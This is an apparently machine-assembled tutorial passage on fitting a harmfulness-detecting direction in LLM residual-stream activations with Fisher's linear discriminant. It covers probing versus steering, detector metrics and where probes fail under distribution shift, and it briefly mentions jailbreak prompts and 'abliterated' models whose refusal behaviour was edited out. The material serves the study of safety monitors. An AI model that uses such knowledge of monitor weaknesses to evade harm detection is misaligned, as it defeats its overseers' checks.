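# Finding a harmfulness direction in residual-stream activations with Fisher's linear discriminant

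## What a harmfulness direction is

A harmfulness direction is a vector that separates a language model's internal representations of prompts that ask for something harmful from those of prompts that do not. The model turns every prompt into long lists of numbers, and the lists for harmful prompts tend to lie in a different region from the lists for benign ones. With enough labelled examples of both, a researcher can compute the direction along which the two groups are furthest apart relative to their spread, then measure where any new prompt falls along it. Fisher's linear discriminant, a statistical method from the 1930s, gives this direction by a formula, without iterative training.

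A harmfulness direction can be used to detect harmful prompts. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful instructions, and some also run a separate classifier over incoming prompts, often a model with billions of parameters. Using a direction takes far less computation because the chat model already computes the activations it needs. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) puts the added time at about 4 milliseconds. A direction can also help diagnose why a model answered a request that it should have refused. The harm may have left no trace in the model's internal state, or it may have left a trace that had no effect on the output. These faults need different repairs, and the answer alone does not show which one occurred.

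### The residual stream

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, first cuts a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting vector for each one, called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from them and adds the result back on, so that every token position carries a running total. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this total the residual stream. For layer $\ell$ and token position $t$,

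$$h_{\ell+1}(t) = h_\ell(t) + \text{Attention}_\ell(t) + \text{MLP}_\ell(t).$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the equation in nearly this form and warns that it is schematic, since real transformers also rescale the vectors between steps. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on one position at a time. Attention moves information between positions. In models that write text from left to right, the update at one position draws only on that position and the ones before it, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) sets out. The choice of position therefore matters when looking for harm. In the prompt "Explain how to pick a lock", the vector at "Explain" is the same whatever words follow, while the vector at "lock" can depend on the whole sentence.

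Residual-stream vectors range from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, according to Elhage and colleagues. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta that is often used in this kind of work, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector. A 20-token prompt therefore produces 640 vectors, or about 2.6 million numbers, before the model generates any text. Most methods choose one layer and one position, or pool the positions in some way, and store only the resulting vector. This vector is the prompt's activation at that layer, and in Llama-3.1-8B it is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

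There is little reason to expect any single one of those 4,096 numbers to track harm. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged set of axes. If we rotated the whole space, and rotated every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. The individual coordinates are in that sense an accident of training. A direction can mix all of the coordinates, and when it is rotated along with the space, the projections of the activations onto it stay the same.

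### Reading along a direction, and pushing along it

We read a property along a direction $w$ by taking the dot product of $w$ with the activation $h$, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products.

$$s = w \cdot h = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d$$

The result is a single score per prompt. When $w$ has length one, the score is the position of the activation's projection on the line that $w$ defines. For example, if $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ in two dimensions, an activation at $(3, 1)$ scores $1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6$, and one at $(1, -2)$ scores $0.6 - 1.6 = -1.0$. With a threshold of 1, a detector flags the prompt behind the first activation and passes the other. An activation at $(7, -2)$ also scores 2.6, because it differs from $(3, 1)$ only by a step at right angles to $w$, and such steps don't change the score. In the full space, the threshold defines a flat boundary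 with flagged prompts on one side.

A direction used in this way is a probe. Its scores have no natural unit, and a threshold chosen for one model does not carry over to another. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured the variance of activations within a class of texts, averaged over the dimensions. It was about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model, so typical distances in the two models differ by a factor of several hundred.

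Reading leaves the model alone. Steering changes it while it runs, by adding the direction to the activation so that all later layers compute from an altered vector. Sadeghi and Becker use the rule

$$h \rightarrow h + a\,\lVert h\rVert\, w,$$

where $\lVert h\rVert$ is the length of the activation and $a$ sets the strength, so that $a = 0.1$ pushes the activation by a tenth of its own length. They apply the push from the last token of the prompt onwards and then measure what happens to the model's behaviour.

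Researchers often use the same vector for both detection and steering, but a vector that works for one may not work for the other. A probe succeeds if its score rises and falls with the label, even if it detects only a correlate of harm. Steering also requires later layers to respond when activations are pushed along that direction. A high detection score is therefore evidence only about detection, and any claim about steering needs a steering experiment.

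### What goes in and what comes out

Finding a harmfulness direction requires a model with frozen weights and a set of prompts $x_1, \dots, x_n$, each with a label $y_i$ that is 1 for harmful and 0 for benign. Running the model on each prompt gives an activation $h_\ell(x_i)$ at each layer $\ell$. The harmfulness direction for layer $\ell$ is a unit vector $w_\ell$ chosen so that $w_\ell \cdot h_\ell(x)$ tends to be higher when $x$ is harmful. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so it gives 32 such vectors. In practice, one usually keeps the vector from the layer that does best on held-out prompts.

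Whoever deploys the detector sets the threshold afterwards, based on how many false alarms they can accept, so the threshold is not part of this output.

Fitting a harmfulness direction can take little data. Llorente-Saguer fits each direction on 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, picks the layer using another 50 of each, and keeps separate prompts for the final evaluation. The harmful prompts for fitting come from AdvBench, a collection of 520 blunt harmful instructions, and the benign ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. Labels in such a set usually come from the prompt's source, so every prompt from AdvBench counts as harmful. The computation uses only these labels, encoded as ones and zeros. Their meaning depends on how the prompts were collected, and "harmful" can mean at least three things.

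Harmfulness can mean that the topic is dangerous, as in a question about which household cleaners give off poisonous gas when mixed. Most people who ask this question, however, want to store the bottles safely.

Harmfulness can mean that a helpful answer to the request would help somebody do damage. Such a request doesn't have to be about a dangerous topic. For example, a request for a warm text message, in the voice of a grandson, that gets an elderly woman to read out her bank code is harmful but contains no alarming words.

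It can also mean that the model refuses, which depends on the particular model. An over-cautious model may refuse the question about cleaners, and a badly trained one may write the message to the grandmother.

In blunt test sets, dangerous topics, harmful requests and refusals coincide. An AdvBench instruction typically has all three, while an Alpaca instruction has none. The prompts from those two sources therefore can't show whether a direction fitted on them tracks topic, harm, refusal or a blend. Separating these requires cases where the labels differ. To separate topic from harm, Llorente-Saguer tests on 250 prompts from XSTest, a collection of harmless questions that superficially resemble harmful ones. To separate harm from refusal, the same study includes "abliterated" models, whose weights have been edited to remove the refusal behaviour, so that a harmful prompt can get an answer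 instead of a refusal.

A harmfulness direction is any direction fitted to separate harmful from benign prompts, even if it tracks something other than harmfulness. A refusal direction is tied to whether the model declines to answer. There is evidence that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately. The two terms should be kept distinct, though the literature uses them loosely.

### Scoring a detector

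A direction gives each prompt in a test set a score. For any threshold, the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful prompts that score above it, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign prompts that do. Lowering the threshold raises both. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold varies. The area under this curve, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen benign one. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

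AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. Even at a false-positive rate (FPR) of 1%, a service that receives a million benign prompts a day raises 10,000 false alarms daily. A second measure, TPR at 1% FPR, therefore uses the threshold that flags 1% of benign prompts and gives the share of harmful prompts caught at that threshold.

A direction can have a high AUROC and still miss most harmful prompts at a low false-positive rate. For example, a test set might contain 100 harmful prompts and 1,000 benign ones, 50 of which are look-alikes such as the question about cleaners. Ranked from highest score to lowest, the prompts might be 40 blatant harmful ones, then the 50 look-alikes, then the other 60 harmful ones, then the 950 ordinary benign ones. Each of the first 40 harmful prompts scores higher than all 1,000 benign prompts, and each of the other 60 scores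 higher than 950 of them. The harmful prompt therefore scores higher in 40,000 + 57,000 of the 100,000 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.97. But a false-positive rate of 1% allows only 10 benign prompts above the threshold, so the threshold must fall among the look-alikes, and the 60 harmful prompts ranked below them are missed.

| Threshold | Harmful prompts caught (of 100) | Benign prompts flagged (of 1,000) | TPR | FPR | F1 |
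|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Among the look-alikes | 40 | 10 | 0.40 | 1% | 0.53 |
| Below the look-alikes | 100 | 50 | 1.00 | 5% | 0.80 |

Real detectors do this too. In Llorente-Saguer's comparison, ShieldGemma, a 9-billion-parameter safety classifier from Google, had an AUROC of 0.94 but a TPR of only 0.30 at 1% FPR, so it missed about 70% of the harmful prompts at that threshold. However, TPR at 1% FPR depends on very few benign prompts. The evaluation used 750, so the seven or eight that scored highest determined the threshold. A few unusual benign prompts with high scores, or a different choice of benign prompts, can change the result substantially.

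The last column of the table holds F1, which many papers report for detectors. It combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful) with recall (another name for TPR) through their harmonic mean, and in counts it equals

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

with $TP$ the harmful prompts caught, $FP$ the benign prompts flagged and $FN$ the harmful prompts missed. Unlike AUROC, F1 needs a threshold, and a paper that reports it without saying how it chose one has left out half the result. F1 also depends on the mix of prompts. Keep the same detector and the looser threshold, but let the benign prompts outnumber the harmful ones by a thousand to one instead of ten to one: TPR, FPR and AUROC all stay where they were, and F1 drops from 0.80 to 0.04. An F1 from a balanced test set therefore gives little idea of how a detector would do on ordinary traffic, where harmful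 prompts may be rare.

### Fisher's irises

The method for finding the direction comes from Fisher (1936), *The use of multiple measurements in taxonomic problems*. Fisher wanted to distinguish species of iris using the length and width of their sepals and petals. He had measurements of 50 flowers from each of three species, collected by the botanist Edgar Anderson. He looked for the weighted sum of the four measurements that made the gap between two species' averages as large as possible relative to the spread within a species. This weighted sum is the dot product described above, with sepal and petal measurements in place of activation entries.

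Combining measurements helps separate classes. Mardia (2023), in *Fisher’s Pioneering work on Discriminant Analysis and its Impact on AI*, reanalyzed the iris data and found that Fisher's rule classified 117 of the 150 flowers correctly using only the two sepal measurements. A version that uses all four measurements and all three species classified 148 correctly. Both counts are somewhat optimistic because they come from the same flowers used to set the weights. Mardia also notes that Fisher formulated the problem without assuming a particular distribution for the measurements. He assumed a normal distribution only later, to calculate error rates and test a hypothesis about how the three species are related. The criterion can therefore be applied to activations whose distribution is unknown, although a claim that the resulting direction is the best possible would need further justification.

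Two years later Fisher (1938), in *The statistical utilization of multiple measurements*, gave the idea its geometric form and described the discriminant function as "a unit vector specifying the direction of one population from another". This is a fair definition of a harmfulness direction if the two populations are harmful and benign prompts. The scale has changed, since Fisher set four weights from 100 flowers when he compared two species, while a direction in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 weights, commonly set from 200 prompts.

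## Computing the direction from class means and within-class scatter

Fisher's method takes the labelled activations at one layer and computes the mean activation of each class and the spread of activations around those means. A formula then gives the direction from these quantities alone.

### Class means and scatter

Take $n_H$ harmful prompts and $n_B$ benign ones, $n$ in total, with activations $h_i$. The class means are

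$$m_{\text{harm}} = \frac{1}{n_H}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{harm}} h_i, \qquad m_{\text{benign}} = \frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{benign}} h_i,$$

and the gap between them is the vector $\delta = m_{\text{harm}} - m_{\text{benign}}$. Scaling $\delta$ to length one gives the mean-difference direction, which many papers use without any correction.

The spread goes into the within-class scatter matrix,

$$S_W = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{harm}} (h_i - m_{\text{harm}})(h_i - m_{\text{harm}})^\top + \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{benign}} (h_i - m_{\text{benign}})(h_i - m_{\text{benign}})^\top .$$

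Each term in the sum $S_W$ is the outer product of one prompt's deviation from its class mean with itself. This is a square matrix containing the product of every pair of entries, including each entry with itself. After summing, the diagonal shows how much each coordinate varies within a class, and the other cells show which coordinates rise and fall together. Dividing by $n$ gives the within-class covariance, $\Sigma = S_W/n$. This matrix gives the spread along every direction, because the within-class variance of the scores $w \cdot h$ is $w^\top \Sigma\, w$ for any $w$.

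The between-class scatter is $S_B = \delta\delta^\top$, so $w^\top S_B\, w = (w\cdot\delta)^2$ is the squared distance between the two class means after projection onto $w$. Ghojogh, Karray and Crowley (2019), in *Fisher and Kernel Fisher Discriminant Analysis*, use this form for two classes. For more than two, they sum the outer products of the class means' deviations from the overall mean, and they note that some researchers weight each class by its size. With two classes, all these versions are multiples of $\delta\delta^\top$ and give the same direction.

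The convention for $S_W$ matters more. The class notes *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) divide each class's scatter by the class size before adding, so both classes have equal weight, while the plain sum above gives the larger class more weight. Both conventions give the same direction when the classes are the same size, as with 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts.

### Fisher's criterion and its maximiser

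Fisher's criterion is the squared distance between the projected means divided by the projected within-class variance:

$$J(w) = \frac{(w\cdot\delta)^2}{w^\top\Sigma\,w} = \frac{w^\top S_B\,w}{w^\top\Sigma\,w}.$$

Doubling $w$ multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by four, so $J$ depends only on the direction of $w$. Ghojogh and colleagues mention another way to combine the two aims, subtracting a multiple of the within-class variance from the squared distance. Unlike the ratio, this requires choosing the multiple.

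To find the best $w$, differentiate. The gradient of the numerator is $2S_Bw$ and that of the denominator is $2\Sigma w$, so the quotient rule gives

$$\nabla J = \frac{2\,S_Bw\,(w^\top\Sigma w) - 2\,\Sigma w\,(w^\top S_B w)}{(w^\top\Sigma w)^2}.$$

This is zero when

$$S_B\,w = J(w)\,\Sigma\,w .$$

The left side simplifies. Since $S_B = \delta\delta^\top$, we have $S_Bw = (\delta\cdot w)\,\delta$, which points along $\delta$ whatever $w$ is. Substituting this in,

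$$(\delta\cdot w)\,\delta = J(w)\,\Sigma\,w \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Sigma\,w = \frac{\delta\cdot w}{J(w)}\,\delta .$$

The fraction is only a number, and the length of $w$ is free, so we can drop it. Multiplying both sides by $\Sigma^{-1}$ leaves

$$w \;\propto\; \Sigma^{-1}\delta \;\propto\; S_W^{-1}\,(m_{\text{harm}} - m_{\text{benign}}).$$

This is the Fisher direction. A zero gradient can also mark a minimum, but the only other solutions have $\delta\cdot w = 0$. There the projected means coincide and $J$ is zero, its lowest possible value. Putting the Fisher direction back into the criterion gives the maximum,

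$$J_{\max} = \delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta ,$$

the squared distance between the class means measured in units of within-class spread.

*Eigenvalue and Generalized Eigenvalue Problems* (2019) instead maximises $w^\top S_B w$ subject to $w^\top S_W w = 1$. Using a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, it arrives at $S_B w = \lambda S_W w$, which is the equation above with $\lambda$ in place of $J$. This is a generalised eigenvalue problem, and with several classes it can have several useful solutions. With two classes, $S_B$ has rank one, so there is only one useful direction, and solving the linear system $S_W w = \delta$ once gives it.

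This calculation assumes that $S_W$ has an inverse. With 200 prompts in 4,096 dimensions it doesn't, so practical versions first add a multiple of the identity matrix to $S_W$.

### Whitening

Whitening gives the same direction in two steps and makes the effect of the inverse easier to see. If within-class variation were equal in every direction, the denominator of $J$ would be the same for all unit vectors, and the direction of the mean difference would maximize $J$. Whitening changes the coordinates so that within-class variation is equal in every direction.

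Choose a matrix $W$ with $W\Sigma W^\top = I$ and replace every activation $h$ by $Wh$. The within-class covariance of the new activations is the identity matrix, the means now lie $W\delta$ apart, and the best direction in the new coordinates is therefore $W\delta$. The score of a prompt is

$$(W\delta)\cdot(Wh) = \delta^\top W^\top W\,h = (\Sigma^{-1}\delta)\cdot h,$$

where the last step uses $W^\top W = \Sigma^{-1}$, which follows from the definition of $W$. Read off in the original coordinates, the weights are the Fisher direction.

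To return to the original coordinates, we multiply a probe's weights by $W^\top$ and a displacement, meaning a step from one activation to another, by $W^{-1}$. The whitened mean difference $W\delta$ therefore becomes the Fisher direction $W^\top W\delta$ if we use it as a probe, and the plain mean difference $W^{-1}W\delta = \delta$ if we use it as a step. This distinction matters again for steering.

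There are infinitely many choices of $W$. *Isotropy Matters* (2024), which applies whitening to embeddings for code search, explains that this is because rotating whitened data leaves it white. *Optimal whitening and decorrelation* (2015) compares five natural procedures. The one that uses $W = \Sigma^{-1/2}$ is called ZCA or Mahalanobis whitening, and others use principal components or a Cholesky factorisation. The choice doesn't affect the harmfulness direction, because $W^\top W = \Sigma^{-1}$ for all of them.

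It is not even necessary to separate the classes before computing the covariance. If a share $\pi$ of the prompts is harmful, the total covariance of the pooled activations is

$$\Sigma_T = \Sigma + \pi(1-\pi)\,\delta\delta^\top .$$

Sadeghi and Becker show that multiplying the Fisher direction $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ by the total covariance $\Sigma_T$ gives a multiple of $\delta$. Therefore $\Sigma_T^{-1}\delta$ is a multiple of $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, and whitening by the total covariance finds the same direction. In *Unsupervised linear discrimination using skewness*, Radojičić, Nordhausen and Virta (2025) show that after this kind of whitening, the means of two Gaussian classes lie along one line, and the within-class variance is less than one along that line and exactly one in every perpendicular direction. Computing $\delta$ still requires labels.

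### Why the correction matters for prompts

Prompts within a class differ in many ways that have little to do with harm. A benign set might contain a four-word question and a page of pasted code, and a harmful set might contain a request for a phishing email and one about a nerve agent. Length, topic and style all change the activation, and some can change it more than harm does. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found this problem with true and false statements in *The Geometry of Truth*. When they read activations at the last word of a statement instead of at the full stop, the largest directions of variation sometimes tracked that word. For example, statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

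If the harmful prompts in a set are slightly longer on average, $\delta$ has a component along the direction that tracks length, and a mean-difference probe raises the score of every long benign prompt. Length varies widely within each class, so multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ shrinks that component.

However, the correction depends only on within-class variance, so it suppresses noisy accidental differences between the classes but amplifies consistent ones. If every harmful prompt in the set ended with a full stop and no benign prompt did, the full stop would hardly vary within either class, and the correction would increase its weight.

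### A worked example

Take two-dimensional activations, with a horizontal and a vertical coordinate. The benign mean is at $(0,0)$ and the harmful mean at $(3,1)$, so

$$\delta = (3,\,1), \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The class means are farther apart horizontally than vertically, but the standard deviation within each class is also larger horizontally, at 3 compared with 0.5.

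For the mean-difference direction we can use $w = (3,1)$, since length doesn't matter. The projected means are $3\times3 + 1\times1 = 10$ apart. The within-class variance of the scores is $9\times3^2 + 0.25\times1^2 = 81.25$. The criterion is therefore

$$J = \frac{10^2}{81.25} \approx 1.23 .$$

For the Fisher direction, we invert a diagonal matrix by taking the reciprocal of each diagonal entry:

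$$\Sigma^{-1}\delta = \left(\tfrac{1}{9}\times 3,\; \tfrac{1}{0.25}\times 1\right) = (0.33,\; 4).$$

The projected means are now $3\times0.33 + 1\times4 = 5$ apart, and the variance is $9\times0.33^2 + 0.25\times4^2 = 1 + 4 = 5$. The criterion is $25/5 = 5$, about four times as high as before.

Whitening gives the same answer. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation turns the mean difference into $(3/3,\,1/0.5) = (1,\,2)$, whose squared length is 5. Dividing by the standard deviations again converts these weights to the original coordinates, giving $(1/3,\,2/0.5) = (0.33,\,4)$.

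To turn the criterion into an AUROC we need to assume a shape for the classes. If both are Gaussian (the bell-shaped normal distribution), take a random harmful prompt and a random benign one. The difference between their scores is also Gaussian, with mean $w\cdot\delta$ and variance $2\,w^\top\Sigma w$. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{J/2}\right),$$

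where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. This gives $\Phi(0.78) \approx 0.78$ for the mean difference and $\Phi(1.58) \approx 0.94$ for the Fisher direction. On the same assumption, the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate is $\Phi(\sqrt{J} - 2.33)$, and there the two directions differ even more.

| Direction | Gap between projected means | Within-class variance | $J$ | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
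|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal only, $(1,0)$ | 3 | 9 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| Vertical only, $(0,1)$ | 1 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Mean difference, $(3,1)$ | 10 | 81.25 | 1.23 | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| Fisher, $(0.33,4)$ | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.94 | 0.46 |

The mean difference does much worse than the vertical coordinate alone because it gives three times as much weight to the horizontal coordinate, which is mostly noise, as to the vertical one. The Fisher direction gives the horizontal coordinate a small weight and does better than the vertical coordinate alone. Because the two coordinates are uncorrelated here, its criterion is the sum of their criteria, $1 + 4 = 5$.

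Individual prompts show the same thing. Each detector's threshold is set halfway between the projected class means, at 5 for the mean difference and 2.5 for the Fisher direction. A benign prompt at $(4, 0)$ is ordinary, only 1.3 standard deviations from its class mean. The mean-difference detector gives it a score of 12 and raises a false alarm, while its Fisher score of 1.33 is well below the threshold. A harmful prompt at $(-1, 1)$ is just as ordinary for its class. The mean-difference detector misses it with a score of $-2$, but the Fisher detector flags it with a score of 3.67.

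The cosine of the angle between the two directions is

$$\frac{(3,1)\cdot(0.33,4)}{\sqrt{10}\times\sqrt{0.11+16}} = \frac{5}{3.16\times4.01} \approx 0.39,$$

so they are about 67 degrees apart.

### How far apart the two directions can be

When the covariance is spherical ($\Sigma = \sigma^2 I$), multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ only rescales $\delta$, so the two directions are the same. More generally, Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, prove that the directions coincide exactly when $\delta$ is an eigenvector of $S_W$, a vector that the matrix scales without changing its direction. In the example, this condition holds for a mean difference of $(3,0)$ or $(0,1)$.

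Otherwise the possible angle depends on the condition number $k$, the largest within-class variance along any direction divided by the smallest. The cosine between the two directions satisfies

$$\cos\theta \;\ge\; \frac{2\sqrt{k}}{1+k}.$$

This follows from the Kantorovich inequality, which bounds the product $(v^\top A v)(v^\top A^{-1}v)$ from above for a unit vector $v$ and a positive definite matrix $A$. With $A = \Sigma^{-1}$ and $v$ pointing along $\Sigma^{-1/2}\delta$, the product equals $1/\cos^2\theta$, and its largest possible value is $(1+k)^2/4k$.

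In the example, $k = 9/0.25 = 36$, so the lower bound on the cosine is $12/37 \approx 0.32$, which corresponds to an angle of 71 degrees. The actual cosine, 0.39, is not far above the bound. A mean difference of $(6,1)$ would meet the bound exactly.

Pham and colleagues give a weaker bound, $\cos\theta \ge 1/k$. For $k = 36$ the bound is 0.03, which permits an angle of 88 degrees. Their proof bounds the numerator and denominator of the cosine separately. The numerator is smallest when $\delta$ lies along the direction of greatest spread, and the denominator is largest when $\delta$ lies along the direction of least spread. No $\delta$ can lie along both directions unless the spreads are equal, so the bound is valid but loose.

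The paper uses the lemma to argue that the two directions are strongly aligned when the condition number $k$ is bounded, particularly after adding a multiple of the identity to $S_W$, and that either can therefore be studied through the other. Even the sharper bound supports this only for nearly spherical data. To guarantee a cosine of 0.9, $k$ must be at most about 2.5. At $k = 10{,}000$, the guaranteed cosine is only 0.02.

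Measurements also suggest that the two directions are not strongly aligned. Sadeghi and Becker compared a regularised Fisher direction with the mean difference for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. They found cosines between 0.25 and 0.46, or angles of 63 to 76 degrees, close to the angle in the example. The directions are clearly related, since two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, but a result about one does not automatically hold for the other. The comparison did not cover harmfulness, for which the angles could differ.

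### Gaussian classes and logistic regression

If we assume a particular distribution for the activations, the Fisher direction turns out to be optimal in a stronger sense.

Let both classes be Gaussian with the same covariance $\Sigma$ and different means. The logarithm of each density contains the term $-\tfrac12 (h-m)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-m)$, with $m$ the mean of the class. Subtract one from the other and the part that is quadratic in $h$, $-\tfrac12 h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h$, cancels. What remains is

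$$\log\frac{p(h\mid\text{harm})}{p(h\mid\text{benign})} = (\Sigma^{-1}\delta)\cdot h \;-\; \tfrac12\,\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(m_{\text{harm}}+m_{\text{benign}}).$$

The log-likelihood ratio measures how much more likely the activation is under one class than under the other, and it equals the Fisher score plus a constant. Thresholding this ratio at the right point gives the Bayes-optimal classifier, which makes the fewest errors possible. How common harmful prompts are affects the threshold but not the direction. Sadeghi and Becker conclude that, under these assumptions, no other score has a higher AUROC, even one from a nonlinear classifier of any size.

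Fisher's direction is optimal when computed from the true means and covariance, but in practice it is computed from estimates. Radojičić and colleagues give a formula for the resulting error in large samples. By this formula, in the two-dimensional example with 100 prompts in each class, the estimated direction is typically about one degree from the true one. But the squared error adds up over every dimension perpendicular to the true direction, and Llama-3.1-8B has 4,095 of these, compared with one in the example.

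The same calculation connects Fisher's method to logistic regression, the most common way to train a probe. Logistic regression models the probability of harm as $\sigma(w\cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and fits $w$ and $b$ to the labels by iterative optimisation. Under the Gaussian model, the true probability of harm has exactly this form with $w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$, so with unlimited data logistic regression would converge to the Fisher direction.

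Marks and Tegmark state this equivalence as a theorem and prove it by whitening. Their version fixes the length of $w$ at one, unlike ordinary logistic regression. Under that constraint the result can fail, because the best unit vector approaches the mean difference when the scale of the data is very small. If the length is free, the equivalence follows directly from the log-likelihood ratio above.

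With 200 prompts, the equivalence is a poor guide to the direction a trained probe will find. When there are fewer prompts than dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate the training classes perfectly. Sadeghi and Becker point out that a logistic probe then approaches the boundary with the widest margin between the classes as its penalty on large weights shrinks to zero. The prompts closest to this boundary determine its direction, whereas every prompt contributes to the Fisher direction through the means and the scatter.

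### When the covariances differ

If the harmful and benign classes have different covariances, the quadratic terms in the log-likelihood ratio no longer cancel, leaving $\tfrac12 h^\top(\Sigma_{\text{benign}}^{-1} - \Sigma_{\text{harm}}^{-1})h$. The best boundary is then curved, and no single direction contains all the information that distinguishes the classes.

In an extreme case, benign and harmful activations along some axis both have mean 0, but their standard deviations are 1 and 3 respectively. Then $\delta = 0$, and any linear score along that axis has an AUROC of 0.5. Scoring by distance from zero instead gives about 0.80. Pham and colleagues base their steering method on such differences in variance, and they model each class of activations with its own variances.

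Unequal covariances are plausible for prompts. A collection of blunt harmful instructions that all follow a similar pattern may well vary less than a collection of everyday tasks. Fisher's direction doesn't become useless, though. For Gaussian classes with any covariances, the AUROC of a linear score is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\delta}{\sqrt{w^\top(\Sigma_{\text{harm}}+\Sigma_{\text{benign}})\,w}}\right),$$

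and the best $w$ is $(\Sigma_{\text{harm}}+\Sigma_{\text{benign}})^{-1}\delta$. This is the Fisher direction when each class's scatter gets equal weight, so with equally large classes it is still the best *linear* score by AUROC. With 1,000 benign prompts and 100 harmful ones, the plain sum $S_W$ would mostly reflect the benign covariance, and dividing each class's scatter by its size first restores the result.

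The best direction at a fixed false-positive rate is generally not the one with the highest AUROC. The threshold that flags 1% of benign prompts depends only on the benign spread, so a direction along which benign prompts vary little can be better even if its AUROC is slightly lower.

### Mass-mean probing

Marks and Tegmark applied the covariance correction to language-model activations under the name *mass-mean probing*. They wanted to find a direction that separates true statements from false ones in the LLaMA-2 models, and they began their argument by criticizing logistic regression.

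Suppose the model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, and the two directions are not at right angles. The unrelated feature varies from statement to statement, regardless of truth. Because the directions overlap, this variation adds noise to any score read along the truth direction. Logistic regression compensates by tilting its weights away from the unrelated feature. The tilted weights classify well but no longer point along the truth direction. The difference between the class means still points along it, because the unrelated feature has the same average in both classes and cancels.

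A small calculation with harm in place of truth shows the size of the tilt. Let harm move the activation by 2 along $(1,0)$. Let topic move it along $(0.6, 0.8)$ with a variance of 4 in both classes, and add noise with a variance of 0.25 in every direction. Topic averages out, so $\delta = (2,0)$, exactly along the harm direction. The within-class covariance is

$$\Sigma = 4\begin{pmatrix}0.36 & 0.48\\ 0.48 & 0.64\end{pmatrix} + 0.25\,I = \begin{pmatrix}1.69 & 1.92\\ 1.92 & 2.81\end{pmatrix},$$

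and the Fisher direction is proportional to $(1, -0.68)$. The vertical coordinate gets a large negative weight even though the class means do not differ along it at all. Its use is to measure topic, so that the probe can subtract topic from the horizontal coordinate. The result is nearly perpendicular to the topic direction, at about 87 degrees. With Gaussian classes the AUROC rises from 0.86 for the mean difference to 0.99.

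Marks and Tegmark define a probe from each vector. Their basic probe is $\sigma(\delta\cdot h)$, applied to activations after subtracting the overall mean. Their corrected probe is $\sigma(\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}h)$, where they compute $\Sigma$ after subtracting from each activation the mean of its own class. They note that the corrected probe coincides with Fisher's linear discriminant. Both are called "mass-mean probes", so the name alone doesn't show whether a paper applied the correction.

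They use the corrected version only when the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements, fitting on a random 80% and testing on the remaining 20%. For every other test set they use the plain mean difference, because the covariance describes how unrelated features vary in one dataset, and those features may vary differently in others.

A Fisher direction fitted on one source of prompts can do worse than the plain mean difference on another. Suppose the harm direction and the noise stay the same as in the calculation above, but the prompts come from a new source whose main unrelated variation runs along $(0.6, -0.8)$. The mean difference still has an AUROC of 0.86, while the Fisher direction fitted on the old source drops from 0.99 to 0.72, because the weight that used to cancel topic variation now adds to the new unrelated variation.

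This split also affects how to read their results. Mass-mean probes were about as accurate across datasets as logistic regression in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, but less accurate in the 7-billion-parameter model. Most of those tests were on datasets other than the training one, so they used the plain mean difference. They are evidence that the mean difference transfers reasonably well, but they provide little evidence about whether the covariance correction helps.

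Marks and Tegmark would leave the correction out of a harmfulness detector fitted on AdvBench and Alpaca and then applied to users' prompts. Since the total covariance gives the same direction as the within-class covariance, it may be possible to keep $\delta$ from the labelled set and re-estimate the total covariance from unlabelled users' prompts. This would work only to the extent that harm shifts the activations by the same $\delta$ in both sets of prompts and that harmful and benign users' prompts share a covariance.

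## Choosing the prompts, the token position and the layer

A Fisher direction can be computed from any two sets of activations. Whether it has much to do with harm depends on the choice of prompts and on the token position and layer at which the residual stream is read.

### Harmful and benign prompts

Most harmful prompts in this work come from a few public collections. Besides AdvBench, Llorente-Saguer uses 200 standard harmful behaviours from HarmBench and 100 harmful goals from JailbreakBench. The benign prompts come from Alpaca and from XSTest's harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) fit their directions on WildGuardMix, which contains both harmful and benign prompts. It also includes jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past a model's refusal training.

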